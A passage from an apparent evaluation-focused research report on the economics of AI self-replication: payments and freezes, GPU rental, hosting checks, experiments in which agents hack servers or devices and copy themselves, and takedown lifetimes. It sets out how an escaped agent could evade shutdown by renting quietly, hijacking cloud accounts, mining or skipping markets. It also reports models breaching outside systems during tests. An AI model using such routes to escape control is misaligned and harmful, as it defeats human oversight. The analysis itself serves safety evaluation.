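Most of the freezing happened quickly. Tether froze stolen tokens on the Ethereum network 37 minutes after they arrived. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) reports that, according to the analysis firm TRM Labs, issuers blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour. Freezing then slowed sharply. Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, have no issuer that could freeze them. Three weeks after the theft, another $2.35 billion, mostly in those two currencies, was still in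 wallets linked to the hackers. Radar Digital adds that Elliptic had found few signs of the hackers converting the stolen funds into usable cash.

Cryptocurrency therefore seems to have moved the payment chokepoint as much as removed it. In 2011, three banks handled most spam sales. In 2026, two stablecoin issuers froze more than a third of the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, with Circle freezing $823 million and Tether over $1.5 billion (Chowdhary, 2026, *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*). But issuers can freeze money only while it is in stablecoins, and few thefts get so much attention so fast.

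### What is left of 10,000 dollars

The money a thief can spend depends on how much the banks or issuers stop and how much a launderer charges to move the rest:

net proceeds = amount taken × (1 − share recalled or frozen) × (1 − fee)

If banks recall half of $10,000 and the launderer charges 30% of the rest, the thief is left with $3,500 ($10,000 × 0.5 × 0.7). The table repeats the calculation with the measured rates.

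| Basis for the share stopped | Share stopped | Left after a 10% fee | Left after a 30% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 50% | $4,500 | $3,500 |
| Domestic transfers in FBI cases, 2025 | 61% | $3,510 | $2,730 |
| International transfers in FBI cases, 2025 | 52% | $4,320 | $3,360 |
| FBI-assisted freezes as a share of all reported losses, 2025 | 3% | $8,730 | $6,790 |
| Binance theft, by November 20, 2026 | 44% | $5,040 | $3,920 |

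The fees are much less certain than the freeze rates. The 10% is what high-risk card processors charged in 2012 to take card payments, not to launder stolen money. The 30% is an assumption. Launderers may charge more than card processors because they risk prison, or less where many of them compete for customers.

The laundering fee matters less than the share of money that gets stopped. Raising the fee from 10% to 30% cuts the thief's proceeds by 22%, while raising the share stopped from 3% to 61% cuts them by 60%. An evaluator with limited time should therefore look for better data on recall rates before looking for better data on laundering fees.

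At two dollars an hour for a server, the lowest figure in the table would pay for about 57 days and the highest for about 182. Both are far longer than the 50 hours that the agent's starting money would cover. Payment frictions alone would not make a successful $10,000 fraud worthless, but they could easily stop an agent that makes a few hundred dollars at a time and loses its account after each payment.

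Individual outcomes can also differ greatly from these averages. The FBI's 61% is a share of dollars, and a freeze may take nearly everything from one thief and nothing from another. A group with a hundred victims can plan around the average, but an agent with only one victim might well end up with nothing after paying for the account that received the money.

The agent does best when the victim pays in bitcoin and a hosting company accepts it. No issuer can freeze the payment and the agent may not need a launderer, so it might keep nearly all of the $10,000. Investigators could still follow the payment through bitcoin's public record of transactions, and the host could refuse the order or close the account. Testers who let an agent spend its takings immediately are assuming something close to this case. To test the other cases, they could have a mock bank recall some payments a few days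 after they arrive, when the agent may already have spent the money.

### Is access to cryptocurrency itself a dangerous capability?

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that the ability to access these tools should by itself count as a dangerous capability, meaning one that could let an AI system cause great harm. They reason that because people can easily exchange cryptocurrency for goods and services, an agent that can acquire it can in effect acquire resources, which is a key part of self-replication. They point out that replication evaluations include wallet tasks for this reason.

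Marino and Juels think cryptocurrency adds dangers that an ordinary bank account does not. On most blockchains, no single authority can freeze accounts or reverse payments as a bank can. Wallet addresses don't carry names, so investigators may struggle to tell which agent is behind a transaction, or whether one is involved at all. Because smart contracts pay out automatically, a supplier, such as a seller of computing power, might do business with an agent without needing to trust it or know what it is.

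The argument is strongest for an agent that already has money. Once funds are in its wallet, it can pay anyone who will accept them, anywhere and at any time, without a bank's approval. A developer who discovers that an agent has escaped can't cancel a wallet whose key only the agent holds, as they could a company card.

The case for cryptocurrency is weaker for an agent that starts with none. The low earnings in trials so far suggest that acquiring cryptocurrency is much harder than having access to it. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Terminal of Truths, whose holdings rose to over $1 million after it promoted a token, but somebody had given it the wallet with the tokens already inside. An agent may also find it hard to convert a token into spendable money at its full value when that value depends on the agent's own publicity.

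Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges and other places where people swap cryptocurrency for money or goods can check identities, and that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. They reply that some services enforce their rules poorly, and that criminals continue to use stablecoins despite the freezes. The Binance figures support both sides, since issuers stopped 44% of the money within three weeks but still did not control the other 56%, even with much of the industry looking for it.

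Automatic payment also works only if the smart contract can verify that the seller has delivered. This is simple for tokens on the same blockchain but much harder for a working server in a data centre, because the contract needs an outside source of information that both sides trust.

Irreversible payments are also dangerous for the agent. Marino and Juels describe an agent that meant to send someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent into handing over about $100,000. A bank might have stopped or returned such payments.

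Cryptocurrency access seems to make an agent with an income much harder to cut off, but does little to provide that income. A wallet task tests only the access, so an evaluator who accepts Marino and Juels's argument should want tasks that start with some funds in the wallet and test what the agent can buy with them.

### Payment systems built for AI agents

Since 2024, payment companies have been building ways for agents to spend money legitimately, which could make some of the older obstacles matter less. Marino and Juels describe two broad kinds of these payment methods.

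Some products connect AI agents to the existing financial system. Visa and Mastercard both announced AI shopping products in April 2025, and Stripe also has tools for agents. Such products let an agent make purchases for a consumer through a card network or bank account. A person has already opened the account, and that person or the bank can close it, so these products don't solve the identity problem for the hypothetical self-replicating agent.

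Other tools and standards let agents pay in cryptocurrency. Coinbase's AgentKit helps developers build agents that manage wallets. The x402 standard lets a website charge an agent in stablecoins. A group of payment companies has introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that covers stablecoins and other cryptocurrencies as well as ordinary payments.

Here it is less clear who has to take responsibility for the agent. A person has to be identified only if the wallet provider, payment service or seller asks. A shared payment standard does not require sellers to accept anonymous customers. Each company decides, and it may ask for more information from someone renting a powerful server than from someone paying a few cents to read an article.

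These systems could also make an agent's behaviour less suspicious. Payment pages built for humans may have treated automated purchases as a sign of fraud. If software routinely buys things, a seller can no longer refuse a customer just for being software, and has to find out whom it is acting for.

There is little sign so far that the new systems provide an income, since sales on the agent-to-agent network in the Manifund trial were tiny. They may matter sooner for spending. If a hosting company rents machines to anyone with enough stablecoins and never asks for a name, the agent can skip the bank, the card and the exchange. An evaluator can check this without renting anything, by recording what each provider's terms require of a new customer who pays in stablecoins.

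## Getting computing power: renting machines or taking them over

Once the agent has money it can spend, it has to rent machines to run on. The rent depends mostly on the size of its model, so $100 could last four days for a small model or less than an hour for a large one.

### What the agent has to run

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of a GPU, or of several GPUs working together. The weights are numbers called parameters, each of which usually takes up half a byte to two bytes. A model with 27 billion parameters therefore needs roughly 14 to 54 gigabytes (GB), plus some memory for the text it is working on.

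Palisade Research's May 2026 paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gives rental prices for the GPUs needed to run two open-weight models. The smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on a single A100, a data-centre GPU that costs $1–2 an hour to rent. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 GB, so it needs two H100s, a newer type of GPU, which cost $5–8 an hour for the pair.

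The strongest commercial models are probably much larger. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 5-trillion-parameter model would fill 63 H100s with 80 GB of memory each. An agent that stole such a model would need either a lot of money or somebody else's data centre to run it.

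An agent can avoid needing GPUs by copying only its instructions, scaffolding and notes, and paying a company for each answer from a commercial model. An ordinary server is enough. The media servers in Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation cost €98 for 30 days, or about €0.14 an hour, and a smaller one would probably do. Most of the cost would be model fees. The table uses an assumed $1 an hour for these, the running cost that Qu and colleagues cite for one model.

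| What the agent runs | Hardware | Cost per hour | How long $100 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, with a commercial model | An ordinary server | €0.14 plus model fees | Roughly 85 hours |
| A model with 27 billion parameters | One A100 | $1–2 | 50–100 hours |
| A model with 122 billion parameters | Two H100s | $5–8 | 12–20 hours |
| A model with 5 trillion parameters (illustration) | At least 63 H100s | $158–252 | 24–38 minutes |

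Running the 27-billion-parameter model continuously for a month would cost $720–1,440. Earning that would take four to eight freelance jobs at the median price of $200, before fees and failed attempts. The 122-billion-parameter model would cost $3,600–5,760.

The agent can reduce what it pays for GPUs. It doesn't need one while it waits for a client to reply, so it could stop renting the GPU and keep a cheap server running to rent another GPU when a message arrives. Several agents can also share a GPU, because one model can handle many requests at nearly the same time. Ten agents sharing an A100 would each pay a tenth of the rent, but they would all stop if the provider shut down that GPU. An evaluator who counts copies should therefore say whether each copy needs its own running model.

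Copying only the instructions looks cheap, but the agent then depends on the company that runs the model. That company can monitor the agent's requests, refuse them or close its account, which would stop every copy that uses the account. An open-weight model may cost more to run, but its developer can't shut it off.

### What hosting companies check

Large cloud companies usually bill customers after they have used a machine, so the companies want to know who will pay. They typically ask a new customer for a payment card and a phone number, and may ask for documents if something looks wrong.

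Cloud companies also limit new customers through quotas, which cap how many machines of each type an account can run at once. New accounts often have a very low quota for GPUs, sometimes zero, and the customer has to request more. Before agreeing, the company can look at the account's payment history and ask what the machines are for. It may also cap a new customer's spending.

These limits exist mainly to prevent fraud and unpaid bills, but they would also slow down an agent trying to copy itself. If an account can run only one GPU, the agent needs a larger quota or another account for each additional model. A cloud account with an approved quota and a record of paid bills is therefore much more useful to an agent than a new one. DomainTools found sellers advertising cloud accounts, but an advert doesn't show how many GPUs the account can use.

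A task that gives the agent a working cloud account leaves out the sign-up and the quota request. Testers could include the quota request with little extra work by starting the account with a quota of zero and having a person play the employee who reviews the request. The agent would then have to explain who it is and why it needs a GPU, and the reviewer could refuse.

Smaller providers often sell prepaid credit, so customers cannot run up an unpaid bill. This removes one of the main reasons to check identity. If the customer pays in cryptocurrency, the provider also avoids chargebacks. It may still care about complaints, sanctions law and its own suppliers' rules, but these concern what customers do more than whether they can pay.

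Dogariu and Pouwelse designed their system around a hosting marketplace where customers can buy, renew and manage a server entirely through software and pay in Bitcoin. The marketplace advertises that it doesn't require an email address. But their system uses servers without GPUs. Because GPUs are expensive and often scarce, a provider that rents out a €98 server without asking questions might still question a customer who wants a machine with eight H100s. Evaluators should check the terms for the hardware that the agent would actually need.

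### What self-funding servers earn and spend

The number of copies can be a poor measure of an agent's finances, as Dogariu and Pouwelse's fleet shows. The fleet started with €10,000, which pays for 3,061 days of server time at €98 per 30 days. It created all 33 of its servers in the first 25 days, which split this server time among more machines without adding to it. The median server lasted 90 days. An evaluator looking on day 25 would have seen rapid growth, even though the fleet had earned nothing.

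The second run had a simulated income of up to ten times the rent, partly because the test network lost about half of the payments. Even after those losses, the servers received several times what they needed. Dogariu and Pouwelse say this income is well above what a real fleet could expect to earn.

The generous income also affected which servers multiplied. Each server inherited a slightly altered "caution" setting from its parent, which determined how much money it kept in reserve before creating another server. While income was coming in, servers with lower settings reproduced about 50% faster. They were expected to shut down more often when income stopped, but they did not, probably because the pauses were too short. In a harsher market, their smaller reserves might bankrupt them.

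The fleet spent €89,082 on servers over 510 simulated days. Storing a terabyte for a month cost €241, compared with €20–25 from a large commercial provider, because the fleet rented small servers at retail prices. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that the fleet could attract only customers whose material other services won't host. An AI agent that sells ordinary services would have a similar problem. Its competitors can rent the same machines, often at a discount, so its profit would have to come from doing better work or finding customers that others miss.

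The agent also has to pay much higher rent. An A100 costs $24–48 a day, whereas one of these media servers costs €3.27. Treating euros and dollars as equal, a fleet that needed an A100 for each copy would have to earn about 7 to 15 times as much per copy to break even. The 10,000 that kept 33 media servers running for months would pay for a single A100 for 208 to 417 days.

### Could anyone stop an agent that pays?

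People disagree about how easily anyone could cut off an agent that pays for its computing power.

Those who think shutting down such an agent would be easy point out that it never owns the machine. A hosting company can switch the machine off in seconds, without understanding the agent or winning a legal case first. The agent also has to keep paying, which gives companies and investigators repeated chances to identify it. Designs that look decentralised often have single points of failure too. The simulated fleet bought every server through one marketplace, so an outage there would have stopped it from expanding. Each server also checked a single code repository every sixty seconds and installed any new version it found, so anyone who controlled that repository could have shut down the whole fleet.

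The opposing argument is that a company can't shut off an agent until it knows which customer is the agent. An agent that rents a GPU, downloads a large model and runs it all day looks much like a start-up doing the same. Palisade makes this point about hijacked servers, but it applies even more strongly to rented ones, because the customer is allowed to be there. If one company closes the account, the agent needs to find only one other that will accept it.

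As with merchant accounts, persistent complaints would probably work better than closing a single account. But there are more hosting companies than there were banks handling spam sales, and nobody currently has a brand owner's incentive to pursue every new account. On the other hand, GPUs are harder to replace than domain names.

Much of the disagreement is about scale. An agent that rented a single A100, used it quietly and paid on time would attract little attention, and it is hard to see how anyone would reliably find it. A thousand copies with an A100 each would cost $24,000–48,000 a day. The agent would need either one very large account, which a provider would want to know more about, or hundreds of small ones, any of which could reveal a pattern. Stopping a paying agent from growing is therefore probably much easier than eliminating it. How much easier depends on how quickly providers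 suspend accounts.

### Taking over other people's machines

An agent that breaks into machines doesn't have to pay rent or convince a provider to accept it as a customer. Three research groups tested this route in 2026, on hardware ranging from data-centre GPUs to television boxes.

#### Servers with GPUs

Palisade's agents had to find a flaw in a website, exploit it to take control of the server behind the site, copy a model and scaffolding there, and start the model. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts (33%) and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 9 of 47 (19%).

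The larger model got full control of the target in 64% of these runs, so breaking in was often not the hardest part. Many of the later failures happened when the agent had to start a second agent to do the copying, or when the second agent couldn't find the files.

Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. But success rates tended to be lower further along the chain. In a separate series of tests with the larger model, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third. An agent with only one attempt at each step would complete all three about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). A real agent could try again if the first failure hadn't alerted anyone.

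The best result, 81%, came from Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model. It had no access to its own weights, so it installed a different model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which had achieved only 19% on the same task. An agent that replicates this way loses much of its ability in the first generation.

Palisade made the task easier in several ways. Each target had one simple flaw, no defensive software and enough GPU memory to run the model. The agents knew the target's address, and the website stored login details that real websites rarely keep within reach. The researchers did not test whether agents could find GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable, which they think would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Only a small fraction of internet servers have a suitable GPU.

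#### A company network with few GPUs

One way around this shortage is to let many machines share a few GPUs. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, and gave it an open-weight model small enough to run on one A100 GPU. When the worm took over a machine without a GPU, the new copy sent its prompts to a model running elsewhere.

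They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, for seven days each time. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. In one run they describe in more detail, it reached 27. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU, so most of the copies in that run could not have run the model themselves.

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. The rest failed mostly because the model wrote faulty code, but other copies made up for many of these failures by returning to the same target and trying a different approach. The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after the model's training. Once it had access to published descriptions of such flaws, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three extra machines that had them.

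The network was unusually vulnerable because every machine had at least one planted flaw and none had security software. Guan and colleagues describe the layout as a worst case because it lacked the internal barriers that many companies use to separate their machines. The model also kept making errors when installing copies, so the researchers wrote tools to do much of that work. With those tools, 88% of successful break-ins led to a new copy.

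The researchers also supplied the computing power in the main experiment, processing all of the worm's queries on a shared pool of laboratory GPUs so that they could run several networks at once. In a separate test with real GPUs attached to the targets, the worm installed a working model and started a copy in 69% of 32 attempts. The worm therefore spread across the network and ran on stolen hardware in different experiments.

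In other respects, the test may understate what a criminal could do. It used a model from 2025, and the researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide.

#### Household devices

Zhou and Freeman asked whether an agent could do without GPUs. They bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and divided Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, among them, since no single box could hold it in 4 GB of memory. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the research, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per second. At that speed, a page of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

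The researchers set up this experiment by hand, using eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices to test spreading. They told an agent to find the computers, copy itself to them and start a model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The model it installed had only 8 billion parameters, so, as with Claude, the original agent was more capable than the one it installed.

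Smaller models still fell short, but they improved when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan reports that their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the test proved much less than the announcement suggested. Nolan reports that he pointed out that the researchers' software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the targets required no password. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that Anthropic removed some security steps.

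Kurtzer is right that the experiment is not evidence that the agent could break into a protected device. It is evidence about the next step, installing a model on unfamiliar hardware, which ordinary malware has never had to do. There is other evidence that criminals can break into such devices in large numbers. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, that infected more than two million of them, mostly cheap television boxes. We still lack evidence that a single agent small enough to run on such devices can do both steps.

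Models can sometimes reach real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes Claude models that got into outside systems because testers had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

### What a hijacked machine is worth

Zhou and Freeman's figures can be used to estimate what the computing power of hijacked television boxes is worth. Stanciuc reports that a botnet of two million devices would have about as much computing power for running models as 40 H100s. Renting 40 H100s at $2.50–4 an hour each would cost $2,400–3,840 a day, so each box provides computing power worth less than a fifth of a cent a day.

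Those two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model at 15 boxes per copy, but each copy would have only two or three cents' worth of computing power a day. An agent with work to do might prefer one rented GPU to a thousand hijacked boxes.

Criminals often make money from hijacked machines by using them to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that earn new coins on a blockchain. An agent could do the same and use the coins to pay for a better machine. Mining requires no customers or identity check, and unlike a large model, it is easy to split among many small devices.

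Rental prices roughly limit how much a hijacked machine could earn by mining cryptocurrency. If mining on a rented A100 brought in much more than the $1–2 an hour it costs, people would rent A100s to mine until the profit disappeared. A hijacked A100 therefore probably earns less than that. An agent that has one would usually do better to run a copy of itself on it than to mine and rent another with the income.

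Mining makes more sense on machines that can't run the agent's model. A server like Dogariu and Pouwelse's rents for about €3.27 a day. If each hijacked server earned that much from mining, the agent would need about 7 to 15 of them to rent one A100. It would probably need many more, because much of a server's rent pays for storage and an internet connection, which don't help with mining. Television boxes would earn much less.

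An agent could also take over someone's cloud account. This is the most valuable target because it comes with the victim's payment history and GPU quota, so the agent avoids the checks that new customers face and can run a large model at full speed. But the victim gets the bill. Two H100s would add $120–192 a day, which a big company might overlook for a while, and the 63 needed for a 5-trillion-parameter model would add about $3,800–6,000 a day. Owners therefore have more reason to look for the agent when it takes better hardware.

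Access to hijacked machines can also be bought and sold, so taking machines over doesn't necessarily avoid the market. An agent that is good at breaking into machines could sell access to those it can't use, and one that is bad at it could buy access from a specialist.

### Can a capable agent skip the markets?

These experiments support the main objection to judging replication tasks by underground markets. Prices and scam rates in those markets describe what people pay to get around providers' checks. An agent that can break into machines doesn't need the provider's approval, so those figures may be weak evidence of whether it can replicate. The objection has become stronger as models have got better at hacking.

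It is also right about one kind of agent, a small open-weight model that spreads among poorly protected devices. Such an agent could keep running even if every bought account stopped working. Zhou and Freeman emphasise that it would have no central point where anyone could shut it off.

But it would be much slower. At 0.39 tokens per second, a copy would produce about 34,000 tokens a day. Guan and colleagues report that their worm needed hundreds of requests to the model for each target. If a copy made 300 requests and wrote 200 tokens in response to each, the writing alone would take about 43 hours. This is consistent with Anthropic's estimate, reported by Stanciuc, of a day or more for each new copy. Palisade's agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes on data-centre GPUs.

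The difference grows as the agent spreads. Going from one copy to about 1,000 takes ten doublings. That would take a month if the number of copies doubled every three days, but only ten hours if it doubled every hour and the agent always had enough vulnerable machines to attack. A slow agent gives device makers and internet providers far more time to respond. They may also notice it more easily, because it has to send very large files between devices that normally have no reason to communicate.

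The agent would also be limited to a smaller model. The television boxes held one with 26 billion parameters, about a fifth the size of the larger model that Palisade tested and perhaps a two-hundredth the size of the largest commercial ones. Small models are improving quickly, so a model that can replicate may soon fit on ordinary household hardware. But defenders will be able to use large models on fast machines, while this agent would run a small one at less than half a token per second. The agent would struggle to earn money, respond to defenders or do anything else that requires quick thinking.

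An agent can avoid these sacrifices by hijacking GPU servers, but there are far fewer of them, and their owners have more to lose. It could use the Toronto team's solution, in which machines without GPUs rely on a few that have them. But this brings back some of the dependence on central hardware that made renting risky, because the copies stop working if defenders find the last available GPU.

An agent could also combine the two routes by starting on hijacked devices, which cost it nothing, and renting a GPU once it had some money. Until then, it could operate without the accounts that are hardest for a newcomer to get. Market prices would then determine how far it could grow more than whether it could start.

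Evaluators should therefore report results for buying computing power and taking over machines separately, and say what size of model each result applies to. A more realistic takeover task would hide a few vulnerable machines among many protected ones, include very few GPUs, and require the installed copy to find and take over the next machine by itself. An agent that installed a weaker model would then pass only if that model could take over the next machine.

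## How long accounts, servers and markets last

An agent can run on a rented server only until someone shuts the server down or the money runs out. The number of copies can grow only if they acquire accounts and machines faster than they lose them. Evaluation tasks usually end the first time the agent succeeds, so they can't measure how quickly it would lose those accounts and machines.

If copies fail at a constant average rate and testers see no failures, the mean life could still be as short as a third of the copies' combined running time, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a single copy runs for an hour without failing, the mean life could be just 20 minutes. To show that it is at least 20 days, testers would need 60 days of running time without a failure, such as ten copies running for six days each. That result would still apply only to the test conditions, because nobody is trying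 to shut down the machines in the testers' own laboratory.

For more realistic figures, evaluators can look at things that defenders do try to shut down.

### Phishing sites

Many phishing pages load images or other files from the company they imitate. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this to track visits to 404,628 phishing addresses over a year, with the help of a large financial company that criminals often impersonate. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and defenders detected it about nine hours in. The 21-hour figure measures how long a site attracted victims, which may be shorter than the time it was online.

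In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) checked 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour. They measured each site's lifetime from when a report of it reached an industry feed until three checks in a row failed. The mean lifetime was 54 hours, but the median was 5.5 hours. These figures leave out the time a site was online before the report, and criminals may have removed some of the sites themselves before anyone took them down.

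A few sites last far longer than the rest. One of the largest attacks that Oest and colleagues recorded ran for 259 days on a single hacked domain. Lee and colleagues found that sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with 1.9 hours for those that changed once. They conclude that changing a site's appearance helps it evade detection. But they checked each site only every half hour, so a site had to survive for about 50 hours before they could see 100 changes. The sites with more changes may have had more only because they lasted longer.

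An AI agent's server would probably last longer than a phishing site. A phishing site has to attract strangers, any of whom can report it, while a server that runs a model and does freelance work has no victims to complain.

### Bought accounts and tolerant hosts

Bought accounts seem to last longer than phishing sites. Google disabled 68% of the phone-verified accounts from the 2014 test purchases within a month of delivery. If the failure rate was constant, the accounts lasted about 26 days on average. However, a defender can disable many accounts at once, as Twitter did when it suspended 95% of the accounts that a group of sellers had registered.

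Some hosting companies tolerate abuse by their customers. Police took down one of them, MaxiDed, and seized its servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) studies the business using databases from those servers. Such a company can have a very different lifetime from a customer's server. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* describes a trend of tolerant hosts reselling machines from many ordinary providers. An ordinary provider might then suspend one customer's server while the reseller stays in business and supplies another. If police seize the reseller's own systems, all its customers may lose their servers at once. An evaluator who gives a lifetime for "hosting" should say whether it refers to the server or the company.

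### Attack-for-hire sites after police action

Some websites sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline, for a few dollars a month. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest services, about half of those then operating. A second wave of seizures on May 5, 2023, covered 11 services, nine of them for the second time.

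Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the time from each seizure to the service's first successful return. This is how long a service was down, not how long it ran before or after the seizure. After the first wave, 25 of the 48 services (52%) came back, with a median delay of 19 hours. After the second, all 11 came back, with a median delay of 42 hours. Most of the operators in the second wave had already shown that they would persist, so the higher return rate doesn't mean that seizures had become less effective.

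The services that returned lost most of their customers, with 80–90% fewer visits to their new sites than to the old ones. But attacks worldwide fell by only 20–40% after the first wave and recovered in about six weeks. Part of that drop may have been seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. The second wave had little measurable effect. Vu and colleagues suggest that new services may have taken over the trade, or that customers switched to other services or methods.

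### The closure of Huione Guarantee

Huione Guarantee is the largest illicit online market that researchers have measured. It opened in 2021 on the messaging app Telegram and belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. According to RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, it handled at least $31 billion in transactions, compared with about $1 billion for AlphaBay, an earlier market. Its merchants sold stolen data, money laundering services and technology for scams.

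These markets combine escrow with a deposit from each seller. According to TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*, deposits often run to thousands of dollars for cybercrime services and can reach tens of thousands for laundering. The buyer, the seller and an administrator complete each deal in a shared chat, and if the seller cheats, the administrator can compensate the buyer from the deposit.

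The US Treasury named Huione Group a primary money laundering concern on May 1, 2025, a step towards cutting it off from the American financial system. Telegram banned thousands of the market's channels on May 13. Sources differ on whether the ban caused the market's closure. RUSI describes the closure as a reaction to the ban, but TRM Labs' *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* dates the announcement that Huione was closing its escrow service to May 11, two days before the ban.

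RUSI calls Huione's closure "closer to a rebranding". Huione had apparently already bought 30% of another market, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* reports. It encouraged its merchants to move there, and TRM Labs found former Huione sellers on Tudou using the same wallets. Tudou's daily incoming transaction volume rose nearly 70-fold. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* describes research by the analysis firm Elliptic, which found that by June 23 Tudou's inflows matched Huione's level before the closure.

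Estimates of when Huione stopped operating depend partly on how analysts assign wallets to markets. When merchants keep their wallets as they move to another market, it's hard to tell whether the old market has ended or the new one has grown. Elliptic found that Huione's inflows fell almost to zero after the ban. TRM Labs at first reported that Huione's volume had settled at $30 million, half its 2024 peak, but later reported a fall of nearly 100%.

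Tudou outlasted Huione by about eight months. On January 6, 2026, Cambodian and Chinese authorities arrested Chen Zhi, chairman of Prince Group, which the US and UK accuse of running scam compounds. Tudou closed its main business that month, as American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down* reports, though The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) notes that its gambling operations continued. Flare's *The Tudou Succession* describes how three other platforms divided its trade.

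Another rival, Xinbi Guarantee, benefited from both closures. Telegram banned its channels along with Huione's in May 2025, but Xinbi opened new ones, and its daily inflows had nearly doubled by late December. RUSI reports that Telegram later decided to stop prohibiting these markets, arguing that they help Chinese users get around limits on moving money abroad.

Xinbi lost its main Telegram channel in September 2026, when the US imposed sanctions on it and obtained a warrant to seize its channels. The government also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets, according to *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026). RUSI reports that Xinbi's trade was $35 million a day, so the seized money equaled about a day and a half of trade, and losing the channels may have hurt Xinbi more.

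### Stopped, delayed or moved

How effective a takedown looks depends on whether researchers count operators or total trade. The first wave of DDoS seizures was fairly effective at removing operators, since 23 of 48 services never returned, but the effects of the DDoS seizures and the Huione ban on total trade had both faded within about six weeks. TRM Labs found that transactions through Huione Pay, the conglomerate's payments business, rose by 50% after the Telegram ban and later settled about 10% above their earlier level. The initial rise was probably because sellers who moved to Tudou relied on Huione Pay.

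Other closures follow the same pattern. German police shut down Hydra, then the world's largest darknet market, in April 2022, and TRM Labs' *Eight Months After Hydra Shutdown* counts at least a dozen projects that appeared in its place. Sellers can also outlast the markets they use. IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026) describes a seller that traded on one Telegram market for about a year, stopped, then opened on another.

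There is also good evidence that trade doesn't always move elsewhere. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier campaign in which British police spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while those on other countries kept rising. Adverts reduce demand, so they don't just send buyers to another seller. In *Booting the booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues also say that interventions work in the DDoS-for-hire market, which they call unusual.

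Buyers who do move may end up on a site that police monitor or run. After police seized AlphaBay, many of its users went to another market, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police were monitoring its server. During the 2022 seizures, British police ran fake DDoS services that showed warnings to people who registered. One purpose, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, was to make customers doubt whether the next site was genuine. A newcomer with no contacts would find it particularly hard to tell which sites were genuine.

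The evidence suggests that takedowns rarely make illicit goods unavailable for long, but a small buyer may not be able to wait. The imaginary agent, whose server costs $2 an hour, would spend $84 on it during a 42-hour delay.

### The growth condition

The lifetime of a copy determines how much it must earn for the number of copies to grow. Suppose each copy earns *r* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run. A fraction *d* of copies fail each day, so the mean lifetime is 1/*d* days. Setting up a new copy costs *K* dollars, which covers its accounts at their effective price, any deposits, and the work of installing it.

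If there are *N* copies, they have (*r* − *c*)*N* dollars left each day after running costs. That pays for (*r* − *c*)*N*/*K* new copies, while *dN* old ones fail. The number of copies grows if the new ones outnumber the failures:

(*r* − *c*)/*K* > *d*, which is the same as *r* > *c* + *dK*

The term *dK* is the daily cost of replacing what the agent loses. Suppose a copy costs $300 to set up and $48 a day to run, which is the high end of A100 rental prices. With a mean life of 20 days, *d* is 0.05 and replacement costs $15 a day, so each copy must earn more than $63 a day. If the mean life falls to five days, replacement costs $60 a day and each copy must earn more than $108 a day.

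The table applies the formula to several lifetimes. The last column shows what would happen to a group whose copies each earned $70 a day.

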